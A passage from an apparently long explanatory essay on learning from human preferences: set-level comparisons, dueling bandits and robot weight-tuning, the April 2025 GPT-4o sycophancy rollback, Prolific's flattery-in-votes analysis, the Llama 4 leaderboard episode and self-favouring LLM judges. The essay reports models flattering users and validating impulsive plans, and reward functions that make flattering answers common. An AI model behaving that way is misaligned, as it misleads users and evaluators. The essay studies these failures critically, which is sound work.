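People in this study compared sets only to evaluate the result. They looked at sets of five pictures and generally found PopAlign's fairer and about equal in quality. Li and colleagues also outline how a person could refine a set step by step until its mix looked right, which would allow for identities that a face classifier doesn't recognise. They left collecting such data to future work because of the cost.

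Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, combine the members of a set differently. They add up exponentials instead of averaging, so the winning set $W$ beats the losing set $L$ with probability

$$\frac{\sum_{y \in W} e^{\beta h(y)}}{\sum_{y \in W} e^{\beta h(y)} + \sum_{y \in L} e^{\beta h(y)}}$$

Suppose the implicit rewards are 4 and −4 for two winning responses and 0 for two losing ones. Averaging the rewards gives a tie, whereas the sum gives the winning set a 96% chance of being preferred because one of its responses has a high reward. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by becoming very likely to give one good response and neglecting the others, which reduces variety. The method is meant to use all the responses that a developer has already scored, instead of only the best and the worst, so the reduced variety isn't a flaw for that purpose. A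 reward model scores each response, and those above the average for the request form the winning set, so the sets again come from judgments of single outputs.

### One verdict copied onto many outputs

Groups also have a use unrelated to variety. Wang and colleagues had two language models of the same family, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, each write five responses to every request in an instruction-following data set. They labelled all of the larger model's responses as winners, which applies a judgment about the two models to their individual outputs. The label is wrong for some pairs because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response.

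With these labels, training on groups of two or three gave better models than training on single pairs. The researchers then used a fifth of the data and had an LLM judge label each pair of responses or groups on its merits. They treated these labels as free of errors, and groups then had essentially no advantage. A label based on which model is better is more likely to be correct for larger groups, because good and bad responses average out, but this helps only if the labels are unreliable.

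A developer who knows only that one model is better than another can still use that comparison for training. But the trained model learns whatever distinguishes the better model's outputs, including traits that had nothing to do with why it was judged better. For example, if the better model also writes longer answers, the trained model will learn to do the same.

### Training on nothing but "new or old?"

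A model can also learn from verdicts on whole versions of itself, without using the outputs for training at all. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, designed a method for search engines called *dueling bandit gradient descent*. The search engine's parameters form a list of $d$ numbers, $w$. The algorithm repeats four steps:

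1. Choose a random direction $u$, which is a small random change to all the parameters at once.
2. Make a second version of the search engine with parameters $w + \delta u$, where $\delta$ sets how different it is.
3. Let a user compare the two versions, for example by interleaving their results and counting clicks.
4. If the new version wins, move the parameters a short way in its direction, to $w + \eta u$. Otherwise keep the old ones.

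Many individual moves are mistakes, because a single user's clicks are noisy. The method works because good directions win more often than bad ones. Let $g$ be the *gradient*, the direction in which the chance of winning rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of that rise. For a small change, the new version wins with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \delta\, g\cdot u$, and the average move is

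$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac12 + \delta\, g\cdot u\big)\,u\Big] = \frac{\eta\,\delta}{d}\,g$$

On average the parameters move straight uphill, but the average progress is divided by the number of parameters, $d$, while each winning move has length $\eta$ regardless of $d$. A random direction often points roughly uphill or downhill when there are two parameters, but almost entirely sideways when there are a thousand. The user's one-bit answer can't show which of the thousand changes helped.

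Yue and Joachims measure the cost as *regret*. For every comparison, they take the share of users who would prefer the best possible version to each of the two versions shown, subtract one half, and add up the results. They prove that after $T$ comparisons the expected regret is at most

$$2\lambda_T\,T^{3/4}\sqrt{26\,R\,d\,L}$$

where $R$ is the radius of the region searched, $L$ limits how quickly the chance of winning changes with the parameters, and $\lambda_T$ approaches 1 as $T$ grows. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/T^{1/4}$. Twice as many parameters therefore take four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and halving the average regret takes sixteen times as many.

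The study's search engine had 367 parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter language model above, the same guarantee would take nearly 500 trillion times as many comparisons, if nothing else changed. The formula is an upper limit, and the method can do better in practice. But learning can be slow even with 50 parameters. In simulations of five test problems of that size, average regret with the best settings was between 0.30 and 0.76, compared with about 1 for parameters chosen at random. All the users in the study were simulated.

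The guarantee also assumes that quality has a single peak and changes smoothly with the parameters. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) shows that neither assumption holds for the most common kind of ranking function, which adds up weighted features of each page. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged, so there are infinitely many best settings. Quality can also change abruptly, because weights of (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost the same point but rank pages by two entirely different features.

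They also compared the method with one that learns from pairs of pages. If a user clicks on the third result after skipping the first two, the pairwise method treats the third page as preferred to the other two and adjusts the ranking function accordingly. The pairwise method did substantially better, both with perfect simulated users and with users who clicked almost at random. It uses the clicks on individual pages to determine exactly what to change, and a verdict on the two versions discards that information.

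Researchers have tried to learn more from each comparison. *Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank* (2018) attributes the slow learning to testing only one direction at a time. The two alternatives it describes are testing several directions at once and comparing $w + \delta u$ with $w - \delta u$. According to Oosterhuis and de Rijke, testing many directions at once makes learning much faster but doesn't seem to improve the final result.

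The algorithm doesn't require users to judge single results. If each comparison were a two-week trial, the verdicts could reflect variety, reliability or anything else the users noticed, and the parameters would move towards what they preferred. The algorithm would not need the reasons for their verdicts. But the verdicts would come so slowly that even a model with a handful of parameters would take a long time to improve.

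### Searching through fewer possibilities

Robotics researchers have worked on the same problem under the name *preference-based policy search*. In one approach covered by the survey of Wirth and colleagues, an algorithm keeps several candidate policies, ranks them by how often people prefer their trajectories, and creates new candidates by varying the winners. As with dueling bandits, the algorithm uses people's judgments to choose between policies and doesn't fit a reward function. Small variations are again hard to evaluate, because detecting a narrow lead takes thousands of judgments. Dueling bandit gradient descent avoids collecting that many before each step by acting on every judgment immediately and letting the mistakes cancel out over many steps.

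It takes less work to train the model first and leave only a few numbers for people to set. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects in houses. The robot's policy takes as input five weights, which set the importance of speed, a short path, exploring the house, looking at objects, and safety. They varied the weights at random during training, so one policy learned to suit any combination. A user then only has to find the five weights that match her preferences.

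To find them, Hwang and colleagues used *group trajectory comparison*. The user watches two groups of trajectories, such as one of cautious robots and one of fast robots. The trajectories within each group are produced with similar weights. She picks the group she prefers, and the algorithm rules out the other group's region of weights. Here people compare sets, and because each group represents one way of setting the policy, the task comes close to comparing two policies.

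The researchers tested it on five scenarios, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child. They compared the estimated weights with weights chosen by experts, using a similarity score that is 1 when the proportions match exactly. Other people then saw two trajectories made for different scenarios and chose the one that suited a given scenario, where guessing would be right half the time. In every row below, the user watched 100 trajectories in total:

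| Trajectories in each group | Verdicts | Similarity to experts' weights | Correct trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |

Comparisons of single trajectories took 500 verdicts to reach a similarity of 0.90. But part of the difference probably comes from the calculations rather than the questions. The group method ruled out regions of weights, while the single-pair method fitted the Bradley-Terry formula directly. Judging by the reported measure of concentration, the single-pair method always put all the weight on one objective. Its score of 0.36 is worse than the score from equal weights, which use no information. Five equal weights would score 0.71 if the experts gave the main objective 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, as in examples that the researchers wrote for a language model.

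The theory behind the method also treats a group as a collection of separate trajectories. It assumes that the user prefers a group if it wins more than two-thirds of the matched pairs. Under this assumption, the theory shows that a user comparing five pairs will pick the wrong group at most 5% of the time. In the closest cases the theory covers, this rule would produce no winner in about half of the comparisons. The assumption would fail for a user who wanted the robot to vary its route from day to day.

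No verdict could teach the robot to vary its route either, because none of the five weights controls that. Searching over only five numbers makes the method practical, but it limits the user to behaviours that somebody thought of before training began.

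## When have the two levels disagreed in practice?

Judgments of single outputs have misled people about a model when the same bias affected many of those judgments. In April 2025, for example, users' ratings favoured a version of ChatGPT that flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Random mistakes do less harm because they mostly cancel out over many judgments, so an LLM judge that often disagrees with people about single answers can still rank models in nearly the same order as they do.

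### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users instead of being honest with them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

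OpenAI gave a fuller account a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each click rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it is still evidence about a single output.

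OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though each change had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and a different way of using the model's memory of users.

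Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Extended use of the whole model | Some felt that it was slightly off |

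No test measured sycophancy, and the testers didn't identify it. Some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back a model with good results. It launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

An A/B test gives each user a whole model, so the disagreement was not simply between judgments of outputs and judgments of models. But OpenAI measured the result partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on these ratings will learn to flatter and will then do well on a test that counts them. The testers' impressions were more independent of the training signal. As with other verdicts on whole models, though, OpenAI could not tell from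 "slightly off" what to fix.

OpenAI also blamed its overreliance on short-term feedback. A user may welcome one encouraging answer and may only recognise the pattern after the model has praised many bad plans. Neither of the company's posts gives figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much users preferred the update or whether they were already tiring of it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

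### How much people reward flattery

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, has tried to measure how much flattery helps a model win votes. In its HUMAINE project, a person talks to two unnamed models about whatever matters to them and then says which was better. Each vote compares two conversations, which show more of a model than single answers do but much less than two weeks of use. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner, on 51 models, collected up to June 2026.

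An LLM scored the conversations for qualities such as flattery and how well the model achieved the user's goal. Prolific then counted two kinds of win. In "taste wins", the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering. In "cheap wins", a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common.

Taste wins and cheap wins together make up less than a quarter of all votes. This follows from the ratio of 2.49 and the gap between the two kinds of win, which Prolific puts at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 and 6 points in 2026. Prolific attributes the narrowing to closer competition. When two models are about equally effective, something superficial is more likely to decide the vote.

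Prolific's other calculation uses nearly all of the votes. It estimates how much each quality raises the odds of winning, first from the pooled votes and then with an adjustment for how strong each model is overall. Converted to probabilities, these are the chances of winning an otherwise even contest with a lead of one standard deviation in the quality:

| Quality | Pooled votes | Adjusted for the models' strength |
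|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
| Flattery | 57% | 53% |
| Length | 48% | 49% |

People therefore rewarded substance more than flattery, and they slightly disliked extra length. On the log-odds scale, the adjustment removes about 60% of the apparent reward for flattery. Prolific concludes that a developer who trains on pooled votes will reward flattery more than twice as much as people actually do.

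The size of this inflation is uncertain. For pooling to inflate the reward for flattery, the models that usually won must have flattered more on average. Prolific instead attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which doesn't fit the figures. If weak models flattered more, flattering answers would lose more often in the pooled votes, and flattery would look less rewarding than it is.

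Adjusting for a model's overall strength may also remove too much. If a model wins votes by flattering everybody, the benefit of flattery is part of its strength, so the adjustment hides it. A reward function that takes whole conversations as input might learn what else makes the strong models good, and then it wouldn't attribute all of their success to flattery.

These findings all depend on the LLM's scores. If the LLM often misses flattery, the reward for flattery will look smaller than it is, and substance might seem to matter more partly because the LLM is better at detecting it. Prolific hasn't released the conversations. It says this keeps developers from training on them, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the scores. The company sells human evaluations, so it benefits from the conclusion that ordinary people have good taste.

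Prolific also re-ranked the models after removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth place to tenth. So flattery had little effect on the models' overall order, but it could still have a large effect on training. If every developer trains on such votes, all the models may become more flattering, and a leaderboard won't show it because their order stays the same.

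### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick. A different version of the model ranked second in voting on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded the public version noticed that its answers lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

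Meta's launch announcement did attribute the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". But in a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025).

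Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could come near the top. In a passage Willison quoted, he said the released model had no such tuning. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that testing a customised version did not break the leaderboard's rules.

Even if the voters judged every pair of answers sensibly, their verdicts were poor evidence about the public model, because it hadn't written the answers. The fall of 30 places overstates the difference, since many models had nearly the same score. It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to style.

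### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested at least 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the month before the launch. The total is 43 if a separate leaderboard for images is included. As explained earlier, the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped. They did, and the 17-point gap was only about 1.1 standard errors, as one would expect from two copies of the same model. But a developer that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from such chance differences.

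The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, reporting about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

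Private testing can also find a version that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. According to The Decoder, LMArena thinks that helping developers find such versions is "a positive thing". That is true if the answers that win votes also make a model better for everyday use, but the ChatGPT update shows that they may not.

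Training on data from the leaderboard raises the same question. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing up to 70% leaderboard data. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an LLM judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted.

### A quality that votes on single answers miss

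In marketing, a model can write good ideas and still be of little use if they are all alike. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) measured both the quality of models' ideas and their variety. For quality, 678 professionals compared pairs of answers from 16 models. Their votes barely separated the models, and the highest-ranked one would beat the lowest only about 61% of the time.

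The researchers then had each model answer every prompt ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers. Claude also came second in the votes, but Gemini ranked low on prompts for campaign ideas, one of the three kinds of prompt. An agency that wanted many different ideas might choose Gemini even though its individual ideas won fewer votes.

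A program measured the variety and nobody compared whole sets of ideas, so this isn't a direct conflict between two human verdicts. The measure can't distinguish useful variety from irrelevant answers. Bhat and colleagues work for Springboards.ai, a company with a commercial interest in AI for creative work.

### Five LLM judges and nine models

People and LLM judges can disagree about many single answers and still agree about which models are better. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how often this happens. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one person's vote, and had five LLM judges each compare the same pairs of answers twice, once in each order.

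The researchers measured agreement on single comparisons with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They compared the rankings of nine models with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by 36, the total number of pairs.

| LLM judge | Kappa, single comparisons | Tau, ranking of models | Pairs of models in the opposite order |
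|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The first two LLM judges ranked the models almost exactly as human voters did, despite low agreement with them on single answers. Part of the reason is that one person's vote is unreliable. With 25 verdicts per pair of models, each judge reliably favoured the same model as the full set of human votes on 22 of 23 clearly separated pairs. On eight of those pairs, 25 human votes were too few to do this reliably.

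But the rankings of the other three were less accurate. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 before the study, but it was 0.667. More verdicts often didn't help. Even with up to 100 per pair, Opus's verdicts didn't settle on the people's choice for 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna's didn't for 16.

One reason was that some LLM judges favoured particular companies' models. Opus and Sonnet, both made by Anthropic, gave Anthropic's models higher scores than people did. People ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, whereas Opus and Sonnet both ranked it fourth. OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's models even more strongly. The study doesn't show who was right, since an expert might also disagree with the voters.

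Agreement between LLM judges from different companies was only a limited check. When Luna and either Haiku or Flash-Lite agreed on a clear winner, they were right on 7 of 8 pairs, while Luna alone was right on 7 of 14. But requiring agreement left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and made the same single mistake, so comparing them did not reveal it.

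The study was small, and the researchers dropped a planned sixth LLM judge for practical reasons after seeing some results. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. The benefit of checking one LLM judge against another depended entirely on Luna.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55 of every 100 comparisons, and two LLM judges, X and Y, compare the same outputs. X reverses 30% of the people's verdicts at random. Y makes only six mistakes per 100 comparisons, but always in B's favour.

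| LLM judge | Agreement with people | A's measured win rate | Model it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 52% | A |
| Y | 94% | 49% | B |

X makes five times as many mistakes as Y but puts the right model first. It needs about 4,900 verdicts to do so, instead of the 780 calculated earlier for a 55% win rate. More data doesn't help with Y.

In general, if $s$ is a model's true score and $b$ is the judge's bias towards that model, the measured difference between A and B is

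$$\hat s_A - \hat s_B = (s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{random error}$$

Random error shrinks as verdicts accumulate, and a bias that is the same for both models cancels out. Only a difference in bias remains, and it reverses the ranking if it favours the worse model by more than the true gap between the two.

Biases that affect every model equally cancel in practice too. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on how well they followed instructions. Replacing one LLM judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but left the ranking nearly unchanged, apparently because a strict judge was strict with every model. The judges largely agreed on the ranking, but they could still share a bias for or against a particular model.

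The formula also explains why models with similar scores are harder to rank, since a small bias can easily reverse a narrow gap but not a wide one. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 LLM judges on 18 models. The best rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's at more than 0.9, but agreement fell sharply when the researchers counted only models with similar scores. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, Kendall's tau fell by about 0.25 for models up to about 40 points apart.

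Gao and colleagues also asked whether the LLM judges that are best at comparing single outputs are best at ranking models. On one data set, they used the same human verdicts to score the judges on both tasks, and the two orderings of judges differed substantially. The orderings matched in Han and Kim's study, but it included only five LLM judges, so the match could be luck. An analyst who wants to rank models should therefore test the LLM judge on rankings, preferably of models that are close in quality.

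Machine translation researchers have long tested automatic metrics at both levels, comparing them with people's judgments of single segments, usually sentences, and with people's judgments of whole translation systems. BLEU, which became standard in the field, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. It can be badly wrong about a single sentence, because a good translation may use different words. Much of this error averages out over thousands of sentences, but a system that habitually words things differently from the human translator will lose points throughout the test, however good its translations are.

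### Does a more accurate reward function train a better model?

A reward function's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output people prefer. Training with a more accurate reward function doesn't guarantee a better model, for much the same reason that Y's 94% agreement didn't guarantee the right ranking. Training can add to the problem by changing how often the model gives answers that the reward function misjudges.

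Suppose a model gives a good answer to 10% of requests, an ordinary answer to 89%, and a flattering but wrong answer to 1%. Developers compare three reward functions on pairs of this model's answers that differ in kind, then train the model with each one. As explained earlier, training makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.25$ here. The first reward function scores a good answer 1, an ordinary one 0 and a flattering one 2. The second scores them 1, 0 and −1, but swaps the scores of good and ordinary answers on a random fifth of requests. The third always ranks the answers correctly, scoring them 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

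| Reward function | Accuracy before training | Good answers after training | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates flattery | 90% | 15% | 82% |
| Makes random swaps | 82% | 69% | Almost none |
| Right order, tiny gaps | 100% | 14% | 0.6% |

The first reward function looks better than the second because the untrained model rarely flatters, so few of the test pairs include the flattering answers that the function overrates. Training then makes those answers common. The third function makes no mistakes, but its scores differ too little to change the model much. A developer could correct that by lowering $\beta$, though no single value works if the gaps are too small on some requests and too large on others.

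These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Sriraman and Block's theorem, discussed earlier, shows that almost perfect accuracy on typical pairs is compatible with a large loss in average reward. Accuracy on the original model's outputs is also weak evidence of accuracy on the outputs that training will make common. A developer can check the latter by drawing new outputs from the partly trained model and asking people to compare them.
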